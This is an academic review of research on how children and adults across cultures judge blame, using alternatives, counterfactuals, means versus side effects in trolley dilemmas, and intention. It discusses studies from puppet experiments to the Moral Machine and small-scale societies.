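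Some alternatives hardly come to mind. The captain who threw the cargo overboard could have thrown his wife overboard instead, but few readers would think of that as one of his options. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, argue that people's default sense of what is possible already reflects their morality.

To test whether alternatives affect blame, researchers have to vary what the agent could do in the story. Asking participants whether the agent could have acted differently is not enough, because their answers may already reflect how much they blame the agent. Most of the experiments on children do vary the agent's options, often by changing how much effort an act takes.

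### Refusing to help when helping is easy

In *Not so innocent*, Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013) ask readers to imagine a child in a grocery store who can't reach a package on the top shelf while Sally stands by. Most people would think worse of Sally if she were a college basketball player than if she were 4 feet 11 inches tall.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain this by a "naive utility calculus", an intuitive sense of costs and rewards that they think children have from very early on. In its simplest form, an act has the utility

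U = R − C

where R is the reward the agent expects from the act and C is its cost to the agent. Observers assume that people act when the reward exceeds the cost. If Sally does nothing, the reward she sees in helping must be smaller than the cost. For a basketball player the cost is close to zero, so she must care very little about the child. For a short woman the cost is high, and she might care quite a lot and still find the shelf too much trouble. If someone does help, the inference is reversed, and a high cost is evidence of strong motivation.

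An alternative can therefore affect a moral judgment in two ways. It can show that the agent could have done better, as in Malle's model, and it can reveal what the agent cared about. In the second case, people use the alternative to infer the agent's motive or intention, so some effects of alternatives may really be effects of the inferred motive or intention.

In the first experiment, toddlers with an average age of 21 months watched two puppets operate a musical toy. One made it play on the first attempt, and the other needed six to eight. Of the 16 toddlers who then chose a puppet to play with, 15 chose the quick one. In the second experiment, a parent asked each puppet for help with the toy, and each looked at the toy, said "No!" and hid under the table. Helping would have been easier for the quick puppet, which makes its refusal worse.

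Two-year-olds did not hold this against the quick puppet, and 12 of 16 still chose it. Among three-year-olds, 13 of 26 did (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 23). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds can see incompetence as an excuse, but guessing would also produce an even split. To check that three-year-olds remembered which puppet was which, the researchers had parents in another group ask only whether the puppets had such a toy at home. Six of the eight children in that group chose the quick puppet, but eight children are too few to settle the matter.

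The later journal article, also called *Not So Innocent* (2015), reports a clearer result. When both puppets refused to help, children still preferred the more competent one, but they inferred that the less competent one was nicer. Children's liking and their judgments of niceness also differed at the Vancouver puppet shows. The niceness inference is good evidence that young children can consider how hard an act would have been when they evaluate someone who did not perform it.

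Even younger children seem to consider how much someone needs help. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed 16-month-olds films of two red circles pushing boulders up hills. Both circles first pushed their boulders up a medium slope. Then one faced a much steeper hill and the other a much gentler one, which it could evidently climb unaided. A triangle helped one circle and a square helped the other. Fifteen of 20 toddlers reached for the shape that had helped the circle on the steeper hill.

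The toddlers might have favoured that character because it looked stronger. Woo and colleagues therefore also showed scenes in which the same shapes pushed boulders but nobody needed help, and in a third experiment they made one climber weaker instead of making one hill steeper. Across the three experiments, which tested 94 toddlers in all, they favoured whoever helped the agent in greater need. Each helper could have helped the other climber, who was struggling in plain view, but the toddlers may just have noticed how useful the help was, without considering that alternative. Unlike in Sally's case, nobody had refused to help or done anything wrong.

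### What would have happened without the catch

In the hill films, toddlers can see who needs help before anyone helps, and can imagine what will happen if nobody does. Psychologists call this hypothetical thought. In counterfactual thought, a person imagines changing something that has already happened and works out what would have followed. Blame usually requires counterfactual thought, because people ask whether John should have opened the door more gently only after the cups have fallen.

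Counterfactual reasoning is difficult to test in children. Researchers have typically asked questions such as whether the leaves would have fallen from the tree if there had been no wind. A young child may not understand the grammar, and one who does can answer correctly just by knowing that wind makes leaves fall, without thinking about that particular tree.

Bridgers, Yang and colleagues (2020) avoided counterfactual grammar in *Whom will Granny thank?* Granny drops two apples, and they roll off opposite sides of her kitchen table. Susie catches one above a trash can, and Annie catches the other above a fruit basket. The experimenter asks which of them Granny will thank. Both did the same thing with the same result and presumably the same intention, so the only reason to prefer Susie is that her apple would have landed in the trash. When Granny drops crushed cans instead, Annie deserves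 the thanks because she kept a dirty can out of the fruit.

Of 42 children aged three to five, 27 picked Susie for the apples and 31 picked Annie for the cans. Twenty-five got both right, whereas about ten or eleven would have done so by guessing. Children who only matched objects with containers would have made the opposite choices, because apples belong in fruit baskets. Among the first 42 children in a planned replication with 96, 18 got both right, which is still better than chance. Bridgers and colleagues are cautious about calling this counterfactual thought, because the children had already seen balls roll off the table into the two containers and could have predicted where the apples were heading before anyone caught them.

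Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping things*, removed such shortcuts one by one. Granny again drops two objects, two friends catch them, and she has only one thank-you sticker to give. A total of 480 American children took part across three versions of the task. The table shows the age at which children began to do better than chance in each version.

| What Granny drops | Shortcut still available | Age |
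|---|---|---|
| An egg and a basketball, onto a hard floor | Choosing whoever caught the nicer object | 3.95 years |
| Two identical objects, for example one ball above a carton of eggs and one above bare floor | Predicting the damage before the catch | 4.71 years |
| The same, but the carton comes into view only after the catch | None of these | 5.02 years |

In the last version, performance rose steeply and approached the adult level at about age seven. These ages apply to fairly attentive children, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a warm-up question about which friend stood by a plant and which by a lamp. In the first version, they excluded 82 children for this reason, leaving 120.

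So at about five, American children can think counterfactually without help from the wording, and can use this to decide who deserves thanks. But the sticker task requires children to consider what would have happened if a friend had not acted, not what else the friend could have chosen to do.

### Having a choice

Before children can blame people for their choices, they have to believe that people could have chosen differently. Four-year-olds already distinguish between someone who is free to act differently and someone who is physically prevented from doing so. In *Developing intuitions about free will between ages four and six*, Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2015) found that six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to think that people can act against their own desires. If a four-year-old believes that a boy who badly wants to throw a ball at a mirror can't help throwing it,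 then the child thinks the boy had no alternative. Four-year-olds condemn such boys anyway, which suggests that they are not judging by whether the boy could have done otherwise.

Gautam, Owen Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual choices and moral judgments in children*, tested more directly whether choice affects children's moral judgments. They told 236 Australian children aged four to nine about two characters whose choice led to a good or a bad outcome, and two who had no choice over the outcome. According to *Children consider their own past actions before judging others*, the second of their two studies involved a "Lego party". Some characters could choose between two items to bring, while others had only one. Lego was the good toy and playdough the bad one.

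Two characters each bring the same disappointing toy, playdough, to the party, but only one of them also has Lego and could have brought that instead. The researchers checked that children understood the key facts, including which toy each character liked best, and asked which character was meaner or nicer.

At four and five, children's judgments depended only on the outcome. From six, they also depended on the choices that had been available. Neuroscience News reports that the influence of choice grew with age for both good and bad outcomes, whether a character had brought the Lego or the playdough. Like adults, children learn to excuse people who had no choice, but the result for good outcomes shows that they also come to think a nice act counts for less if the person could not have done anything else.

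Other experiments on kindness produced similar results. *What If Pascale Had Gone to Another School* (Genç and Nyhout, 2024) describes a study in which Zhao and colleagues told children about Sophie, who waits in line for a snack behind a friend. One friend chooses from two apples and a banana, and takes an apple. Another chooses from an orange, an apple and a banana, and takes the orange. Sophie is left with an apple and a banana either way, but the first friend could have taken the only banana and left her without a choice. The second friend would have left her a choice by taking any of the three fruits. By six, children thought the first friend was nicer.

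In *Being Nice by Choice*, Wong, Cordes and colleagues (2023) had children think of the alternatives themselves. They told 87 children aged four to eight about a character who shared a sticker with a friend, then asked for either one or five other things the character could have done with it. The children then compared this character with another who had been told to give the sticker away. Those who had thought of something selfish, such as keeping the sticker, rated the character with a choice more favourably than children who hadn't. The researchers didn't assign children to think of selfish alternatives, so those who did may have differed in other ways. The researchers controlled how many alternatives each child had to think of, and children asked for five were more likely than those asked for one to give resources to characters with a choice. Older children also favoured the character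 with a choice more than younger children did, whatever alternatives they had thought of.

In all these stories, the character's choice is also evidence of their attitude. A character who brings playdough when Lego was available presumably doesn't care much about the party, whereas one who only has playdough may care a great deal. Six-year-olds might therefore be responding to that attitude and not to the missed alternative itself. A story in which the character could have found the Lego at the back of a cupboard but never looked would come closer to separating these two explanations.

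### The alternatives that children imagine

Adults think first of alternatives in which nobody does anything wrong. Genç and Nyhout (2025), in *The Effect of Moral and Statistical Norm Violations in Children's Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested whether 191 children in Britain do the same. Their first study used a school version of the professor and the pens. Pupils in the Cats class may take pencils, and pupils in the Penguins class may take only notebooks. Oliver, a Cat, and Freddie, a Penguin, each take a pencil. When a teacher needs one, there are none left. The experimenter asked the children what could have happened differently so that the teacher would have had a pencil.

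If either boy had left his pencil, the teacher would have had one. But of 189 answers from 96 children aged four to nine, 107 changed what the rule-breaker did and only two changed what the rule-follower did. The rest changed something else, such as the number of pencils, or missed the point of the question. Changing the rule violation became more common with age, and the researchers estimate that it exceeded chance from about age six and a quarter. That age is less informative than the contrast between 107 and two, and it is rather arbitrary, since it's hard to say what chance means for an open question.

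A second study, of 95 children aged six to eleven, replaced the rule with a habit. In this version, Freddie is allowed to take a pencil but has always taken a notebook until today. When children imagined alternatives, they also changed the unusual behaviour, but they started doing this at a later age than with broken rules.

Morality and alternatives therefore seem to influence each other by about age six. Around then, children start to judge people by the alternatives those people had, and children's own sense of right and wrong already guides which alternatives they think of.

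### Competent toddlers and incompetent five-year-olds

A toddler can favour whoever helps with a harder task, yet a five-year-old takes no notice of whether a character had a choice. Part of the explanation is that toddlers can see everything they need. Both climbers are struggling in front of them, and they only have to reach for the helper they prefer. In the Lego story, the alternative is a toy that nobody brought. Children have to think of it after the story has ended, and use it to judge a person who has just produced a pleasant or disappointing result.

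But five-year-olds can also think about events that never happened, as the sticker task shows. *A Counterfactual Pathway to Responsibility Judgments in Children* offers a possible reason why they don't use this ability to judge choices. It distinguishes three abilities: understanding that someone could have chosen differently, working out what would have happened if they had, and identifying which of the many possible alternatives is relevant. Four-year-olds have at least the beginnings of the first. Rose and colleagues found the second at about five. For the third, children in Genç and Nyhout's pencil study began to focus on the broken rule at about six. If judging by choice requires all three abilities, it should appear at about six, as it did in Australia. The ages fit this explanation, but they come from different children doing very different tasks.

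On this account, five-year-olds should do better when an adult points out the relevant alternative. Genç and Nyhout (2024) found some support for this. They told 91 five- and six-year-olds about Pascale, whose new classmates leave her to paint and play alone. Some children then saw another school, where everyone would have welcomed her. These children judged what had actually happened much more harshly than children who had not seen the alternative, and age made no detectable difference. Other children saw a school where the pupils would have broken Pascale's toy. They felt happier about what had actually happened, but did not judge it more acceptable.

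The experiment doesn't quite show that five-year-olds judge people by the alternatives those people had. Genç and Nyhout asked whether what happened at the school was good or bad, and Pascale's family, not the children who ignored her, could have chosen the other school. The researchers also excluded 13 children who failed questions about the alternative, and stopped testing four-year-olds after five of the first eleven failed the control questions.

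Outcomes may also distract children from the alternatives an agent had. In the sticker task, both objects are safely caught, so the outcomes don't differ. But the stories about toys end well or badly, and children of four and five often judge by outcome even when they have heard about a good intention. If a vivid outcome can make children overlook an intention they have been told about, it could easily make them overlook an alternative they have to imagine. Children's feelings about their own choices develop at a similar age. *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions* summarizes studies in which children choose one of two boxes and then see what was in the other. They usually begin to report regret at about five or six, and relief at about seven or eight.

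### Choice outside Western countries

Nearly all these children live in the United States, Britain or Australia. The estimate that children start at age six to consider whether a person had a choice therefore comes from a few rich, English-speaking countries, where adults often offer small children choices.

Zhao and colleagues found that by age six, children in China also favoured a character who left other people a choice of snack. In *A comparison of American and Nepalese children's concepts of freedom of choice and social constraint*, Chernyak, Kushnir and colleagues (2013) interviewed children aged four to eleven. In both countries, children thought that people can choose to follow their preferences but cannot choose to do the impossible. Young children in both countries also thought that social obligations limit what a person can do. American children thought this less as they grew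 older, but Nepalese children did not show the same change.

Even if people everywhere judge an agent by the alternatives open to him, they may disagree about which alternatives he had. Suppose a son harms a neighbour on his father's orders. An American ten-year-old may think the son could have refused, while a Nepalese ten-year-old may think he couldn't. Both may be applying the rule that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided. But Chernyak and colleagues asked what people can choose to do, not whether they deserve blame, so their interviews don't show whether Nepalese children would excuse the son.

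## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

People may judge two agents differently even when both have the same alternatives and cause the same number of deaths, because the deaths fit differently into their plans. Harm is a means if the agent's plan needs it, and a side effect if the plan would work without it. A commander who bombs civilians to break an enemy's will uses their deaths as a means. A commander who bombs a military target, knowing that as many civilians nearby will die, causes their deaths as a side effect. Psychologists have mostly studied this distinction with trolley problems, stories in which a runaway train will kill five people unless somebody does something that kills one. The legal scholar John Mikhail used such stories to develop the most explicit account of why moral judgment should work the same way everywhere.

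### An analogy with language

English speakers can usually tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that they know the rules unconsciously, and that children learn languages so readily because some of this knowledge is innate. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that moral judgment might work similarly, and Mikhail developed the idea into a theory.

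*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) adapts Chomsky's questions about language to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. It distinguishes the operative principles that produce a person's judgments from the expressed principles the person offers to justify them. If the two differ, researchers can't discover the operative principles by asking people to explain their judgments. They have to vary the stories people are judging and see which changes affect their judgments.

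Mikhail (2007) relies on two arguments in *Universal moral grammar*. The first is that people can judge any number of new acts, so they must have rules for producing verdicts and not just a list of them. The second is that children acquire these rules more easily than their experience can explain, so part of the knowledge must be innate. The second argument depends on the first, but the first could be right even if children learn all the rules.

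### From a story to a verdict

On Mikhail's account, someone who hears a trolley story quickly and unconsciously takes these steps:

1. Put the events in order and work out what causes what.
2. Mark each effect as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
3. Infer what the agent is trying to bring about.
4. Arrange the agent's acts in a tree. By moving a hand the agent throws a switch, by throwing the switch the agent turns a train, and so on up to the goal. Whatever lies on this trunk below the goal is a means, and whatever branches off it is a side effect.
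5. Apply moral rules to the tree.

Mikhail takes two of these rules from law. One forbids battery, which is harmful contact with people who have not consented to it. The other, the principle of double effect, can justify an act that the first rule would forbid. It permits an act with good and bad effects if:

- the agent does not intend the battery itself, either as a goal or as a means
- the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones
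- the good effects outweigh the bad ones
- no morally better alternative is available.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues, 2007) uses two stories that differ only in the agent's plan. Ned sees a train heading for five men. He can send it onto a side track that rejoins the main line ahead of them. A heavy man is standing on the side track, and hitting him will kill him but slow the train enough for the five to escape. Oscar faces the same situation, except that a heavy object on the side track will slow the train, and a man is standing in front of the object.

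| | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| **What he does** | Turns the train onto the loop | Turns the train onto the loop |
| **What slows the train** | The man's body | The object behind the man |
| **If the man were not there** | The five would die | The five would still escape |
| **Hitting the man is** | A means | A side effect |
| **Deaths** | One | One |
| **Verdict under double effect** | Forbidden | Permitted |
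| **Participants who called it permissible** | 56% | 72% |

Ned does not need the man to die, because the five would still escape if the man survived the collision. But he does need the train to hit the man, so the rule against battery does not excuse him.

Whether Oscar may send the train onto the loop depends on his alternatives. If he could have sent it down an empty track, the principle would forbid him to choose the loop. Hauser and colleagues included control stories in which an agent could avoid causing a death at no cost, and only 2.7% of participants said the agent could permissibly cause it anyway. This result does not favour double effect over its rivals, since someone who considered only the number of deaths would give the same answer. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) found across 46 dilemmas that judgments depended on whether the harm was avoidable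 as well as on whether the agent intended it.

### Judging without being able to explain

About 5,000 people took part in the 2007 study through a Harvard website. Besides the Ned and Oscar cases, they judged two that are better known. Denise turns a train away from five people and towards one, and 89% called this permissible. Frank pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five, and only 11% called that permissible. But Frank also differs from Denise in using physical contact and in exposing the man to a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. When only the plan differs, as with Ned and Oscar, the gap is 16 percentage points instead of 78.

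Every group large enough to test showed the smaller gap, whether participants were grouped by age, sex, education, religion or exposure to moral philosophy. Participants could not be grouped by country because, although they came from 120 countries, the great majority were American.

Hauser and colleagues also asked people why they had judged two cases differently, and accepted any real difference between the stories as a sufficient justification. Even so, 70% of the 330 usable answers about Denise and Frank failed to give one. Some people said it was a gut feeling, and others appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other. Among those who had read moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the rest. The researchers discarded another 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story, for example that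 the agent could have sacrificed himself instead. These discarded answers may still reveal something about how people think, since some participants evidently considered alternatives that the story had left out.

The evidence about Ned and Oscar is much weaker. Only 5.8% of people who judged both in one session gave them different verdicts. To find more people who did, Hauser and colleagues wrote to those who had seen only one of the stories and had either condemned Ned or approved of Oscar, and asked them to judge the other. On average, 20 weeks passed between the two judgments. Of the 207 who replied, 33% condemned Ned and approved of Oscar, as double effect predicts. Only three of the 23 whose explanations were usable could justify the difference.

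Hauser and colleagues take this as a sign that the principle works below awareness. But they wrote only to people whose first answer agreed with it, so anyone who gave the opposite answer the second time counted as drawing the distinction. Some of these people may have felt differently about such cases five months later, in which case they had no hidden principle to explain. And if so few people distinguish Ned from Oscar when they see the two cases together, people may not endorse the distinction once they notice it.

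### The presumption of good intentions

The third step on Mikhail's list is hard because people are rarely told what the agent intends. For example, they may read that a man throws a switch, saving five people and killing one, but not which of these he wanted to do. Mikhail proposes that people presume innocence: without evidence to the contrary, they assume that an agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones.

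Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested this in *Presumed Innocent?* by telling some participants what the agent wanted and leaving others to guess. In the first experiment, Hank turns a train away from five men and towards one. A man who wanted deaths would have left the train alone, so participants might infer that Hank means well. The second experiment therefore reversed the numbers, so that Hank saves one man and kills five.

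The third experiment used a gentler story for 133 children aged three to six. A squirrel is about to eat five children's cookies. Sally puts up a gate, which protects the five cookies but sends the squirrel to another child's cookie. The children said whether Sally had made that child sad on purpose, whereas adults judged whether Hank acted to save or to kill.

| | Intention not stated | Good intention stated | Bad intention stated |
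|---|---|---|---|
| **Five saved, one killed: he acted to save** | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| Permissible | 72% | 78% | 49% |
| **One saved, five killed: he acted to save** | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| Permissible | 30% | 35% | 18% |
| **Children: not on purpose** | 66% | 60% | 14% |
| She should have done it | 60% | 72% | 22% |

In each experiment, participants who had to guess what the agent intended answered much like those who were told that the agent meant well. Even when Hank killed five people to save one, 95% assumed that he was trying to save the one. Most still thought he acted impermissibly, as expected if an act is permissible only when its good effects outweigh the bad.

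The adult results may slightly exaggerate the presumption, because participants had to choose between saving and killing and could not say that Hank wanted both. The children's presumption was weaker. Forty percent of those who heard that Sally wanted to protect the five cookies still said she made the other child sad on purpose.

Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is innate or learned. They point out that their participants generally came from fairly stable, nonviolent homes, and a child who mostly meets well-meaning people could learn to expect good intentions. The cookie story also doesn't test whether children apply double effect, because it has no version in which Sally needs the squirrel to eat the one cookie.

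### Forty-two countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers in ten languages from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The visitors chose what the man in each of three cases should do. In Switch, as in Denise's case, the one death is a side effect. In Loop, as in Ned's case, the victim's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the man has to push the victim.

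On average across countries, 81% favoured sacrificing one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Results from smaller studies had been less uniform. In an earlier project, support for the sacrifice was reliably higher in Switch than in Loop in only 11 of the 19 countries, although many of the samples from the other countries were too small to detect a modest difference.

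The gap between Switch and Loop is the most relevant to means and side effects, and it is small. Awad and colleagues report an effect size of about 0.10, although the two averages imply about 0.2 on the same measure. The gap seemed fairly similar across countries once the samples were large. The larger gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more, which suggests that culture affects how people feel about pushing someone more than how they judge harm used as a means.

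Countries also differed in how readily people accepted a sacrifice at all. Acceptance was higher where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who must keep the same friends for life are more careful about expressing opinions that make them look untrustworthy.

The participants had internet access and had sought out a website about moral dilemmas, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men. This may be one reason 51% accepted Footbridge, while only 11% had accepted Frank's push on the Harvard site. The questions also differed, and acceptance seems to have risen among people born more recently.

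In a study of 45 countries, Bago and colleagues (2022) separately varied whether the agent intended the harm and whether the agent used personal force, such as a push. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes the results as broadly consistent with those from the 42 countries. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. In Western countries it mattered more when the harm was intended, but the evidence for this effect was inconclusive elsewhere. There is therefore better evidence that the aversion to pushing is universal than that the role of intention is.

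### Three small-scale societies

Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) presented similar dilemmas to people in a rural Maya community in Mexico, who judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. But unlike most Western participants, they did not judge causing a death to be worse than letting it happen. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspect that this reflects the community's "highly intertwined social relations" and accompanying obligations. People with strong obligations to each other may not see standing by as much of an excuse.

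Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, describe the Maya result as a combined effect of means and physical contact, so the use of harm as a means may not fully explain it. Their own study has the same limitation. They worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua, and added a version in which stampeding cattle replace the trolley. In their first study, 94% would close a gate to divert the cattle from five men towards one, and 62% would push a man into the cattle's path. The difference was smaller with the trolley (94% against 78%) and could be due to chance.

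In a second study, 120 villagers rated the acts on a five-point scale, and the difference nearly disappeared. The average rating was 3.70 for turning the trolley and 3.64 for pushing the man. For the cattle, the averages were 3.68 and 3.44. Neither difference was reliable. Like the Maya participants, the villagers did not judge acting to be worse than standing by.

Their comments suggest that they took the dilemmas seriously but considered consequences that weren't in the stories. One person said that five deaths would leave many children abandoned, and another that burying five people is a lot of work. Among the Yali of Papua, by contrast, people rarely agreed to sacrifice one man for five. Sorokowski and colleagues attribute this largely to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge. A Yali man who refuses to act may therefore be avoiding a feud rather than obeying a rule against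 battery.

The evidence from small-scale societies thus only weakly supports a universal distinction between means and side effects. It does not refute one either, since a difference of 16 percentage points, found among thousands of Americans, would be easy to miss among 120 villagers. A better test would use cases like Ned and Oscar, which involve no pushing, with enough participants to detect a difference of that size.

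### Plans without morality

Even if everyone distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect, they may not need a moral rule to do so. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, propose that people draw the distinction with a general ability to interpret plans, which they also use when nothing moral is at stake. In their account, people see a means as more intended than a side effect, and they judge intended harm more harshly.

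To test this, Cushman and Young rewrote moral dilemmas to be about trivial matters. In one original, a driver taking five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff; in the new version, he is hurrying to the theatre and knocks off a rock. Forty people recruited through Harvard judged either the moral stories or the trivial ones. Even in the trivial stories, participants thought that agents intended the means more than the side effects, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. They did not think that agents had done more to cause the means than the side effects. This counts against Royzman and Baron's rival proposal that harm as a means seems worse because it seems more directly caused.

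A second experiment, with 500 people, compared failed attempts with accidental harm. In one of its stories, a burglar running from a policeman knocks over a barrel. He does this either to hit a bystander, so that the policeman will stop to help, or to make the policeman jump aside, in which case the barrel also hits the bystander. When the burglar tried and failed, people judged the plan that used the bystander to be more wrong (5.34 against 4.67 out of 7). When the harm was accidental, they did not, and the average for that version was slightly lower (2.37 against 2.76). The distinction between means and side effect seems to matter only when people can attribute an intention to cause harm.

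Like Mikhail's account, this proposal has people work out the agent's plan before they apply a moral rule. The two differ on whether the rule itself has to mention means and side effects, or only intended harm. If people draw the distinction mostly through a general ability to understand plans, it could be universal without being evidence for a special moral faculty.

The effect of physical contact is harder to explain this way. In the trivial stories, touching an object did not make an agent seem to intend or cause the result any more. So something besides Frank's plan must also make his push seem worse. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that separated intention from personal force and found sacrifices least acceptable when both were present.

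### The Knobe effect

Cushman and Young used trivial stories partly because moral judgments can influence what people regard as intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who approves a programme that will increase profits. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment, which he does not care about. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme instead helps the environment, and he cares just as little, most say he did not help it intentionally. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen later found the same asymmetry in children as young as four.

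The Knobe effect poses a problem for any theory in which people first identify the intention and then use it to reach a verdict. If the badness of a side effect makes it look intended, then moral judgment also influences how people identify intentions. In the moral stories in Cushman and Young's experiment, for example, participants rated the death as more intended when the agent touched the victim, although contact had no such effect in the trivial stories.

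It also seems to contradict the presumption of innocence. People assume that Hank doesn't intend the bad effect of his act, yet they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Levine and colleagues asked adults why Hank threw the switch, which is a question about his goal. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", and people may use that word for harm that someone foresees and doesn't bother to avoid. The chairman also says that he doesn't care, while Hank says nothing. The young children who judged Sally answered a question closer to Knobe's, whether she made a child sad "on purpose". This may be why so many said yes even after hearing that she meant well.

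If this is right, the chairman intends the harm only in a loose sense. He is not trying to bring it about, and his plan would work just as well without it. Researchers who ask whether a harm was "intentional" may therefore be measuring people's disapproval as well as their understanding of the plan.

### From shared judgments to innate rules

Mikhail and colleagues had tested 125 adults by 1998. The participants largely agreed about which acts were permissible, but they gave very different reasons and could not state the principles behind their judgments. Mikhail and colleagues argue that adults cannot explicitly teach children principles they are unaware of, and propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

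But children learn many things that nobody explains to them, such as how close to stand to a stranger. They could learn to judge harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect by noticing when adults get angry and which excuses adults accept. Railton (2017) models moral learning on learning about causes and about what is valuable. To show that such learning is not enough, defenders of an innate grammar would need to know what children see and hear, and how early children distinguish cases like Ned's from cases like Oscar's. *Early ethics* notes that very few trolley studies involve children.

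Awad and colleagues think that basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, explain why the order of Switch, Loop and Footbridge is the same across countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. People everywhere have reason to be wary of someone who would use them as a means, so different societies could each have learned the same order. Even if basic processes explain it, they could be the general ones that Cushman and Young describe.

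In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin (2012) argues that Mikhail's moral grammar misdescribes people's judgments. Large minorities reject the verdicts it predicts, men and women judge differently, and people favour children, relatives and members of their own group. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thinking.

Defenders can reply with another distinction from linguistics, between competence and performance. People who know their language well still make mistakes when tired, and linguists do not treat those mistakes as part of the grammar. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, compares moral judgment to mathematics: loud techno music affects how well people solve problems, but nobody would study it to learn how the mind does mathematics. On this view, researchers should build the theory on considered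 judgments, made without self-interest, passion or factual error, and a preference for one's own relatives might not count.

That is a reasonable precaution, but it could protect the theory from any counterexample. Researchers need a way to identify distorted judgments other than by their disagreement with the theory. Ned is a difficult case for the defenders because the participants had nothing to gain and no relatives on the track. Double effect forbids what he does, yet 56% of them called it permissible. The difference between Ned and Oscar fits better with the idea that people count harm as a means against an agent, but weigh it against the lives saved, than with a rule that simply forbids it.

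## Intentions and excuses across societies

Ned and Oscar both turn the train on purpose, so stories like theirs can't show whether people excuse a harm that nobody intended. A story about a man who mistakes a stranger's bag for his own and takes it is a simpler test. Barrett and colleagues tested the moral intent hypothesis by telling stories of this kind to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba cattle herders in Namibia, and villagers who fish and garden on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

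### Four wrongs

Each participant heard four stories about different wrongs: a man took someone's bag in a market, put insecticide in the village water supply, hit another man, or ate something the community disapproves of (dog in Los Angeles, snake among the Hadza). In one story he acted on purpose, and in another by accident. The other two didn't state his intention but gave him a motive, in one case for the act (for example, he had seen something expensive in the bag) and in the other against it (he had seen that the bag held nothing of value). Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

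Having a motive made verdicts harsher by about as much as acting on purpose did, so Barrett and colleagues combined the two as "high intent". They grouped accidents and cases where the man had a motive against the act as "low intent". Across all societies and stories, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by five. For example, if half the listeners would call the low-intent act at least "bad", about 83% would say so of the high-intent act. The odds rose twentyfold for theft, which would turn 50% into 95%, and sevenfold for poisoning. For the food taboo they rose only 1.5-fold, which would turn 50% into 60%, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

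Societies varied considerably around these averages. High intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba, and among the Hadza it also made little or no difference to some judgments of theft and poisoning. Participants saw those two acts as the most harmful of the four, so these results count heavily against the strong moral intent hypothesis, according to which intention plays much the same role everywhere, especially in cases of harm.

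Societies disagreed least about how much intention matters when judging the food taboo, and most when judging theft. Barrett and colleagues had reason to expect the reverse, since Western research had singled out purity as the area where intention counts for less. But societies have little room to differ over intention if it hardly affects judgments anywhere. Some participants may also have seen nothing to judge, since those in Los Angeles rated eating dog as roughly neutral whether or not the man knew what he was eating. The low figure for food is therefore poor evidence that purity is special. Kupfer and colleagues report that intention matters as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones in newer studies that give participants equally clear information about intention in both cases. This was true even in Iran, where purity is a prominent moral concern.

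The study combined motive with intention, so the fivefold figure is not a pure measure of intention as opposed to accident. A man who sees nothing worth stealing in a bag may still take it deliberately. A society whose members cared whether an act was accidental but not about its motive would therefore show a weaker effect. The samples were also small. Yasawa had 66 participants, but the other nine societies averaged 28, so in a typical one only about 14 people heard the high-intent version of any given story. The lack of a significant effect among the Himba is compatible with a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

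### What the scales measure

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a blog post about the ten-society study, Sperber (2016) doubts that the study's numbers can be compared across societies. He thinks words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" are unlikely to match closely enough across languages. Yasawans gave much the same mild ratings to every act, deliberate or not, and Sperber suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story is also about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other, and ethnographers have reported that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. This matters because societies differed most over theft.

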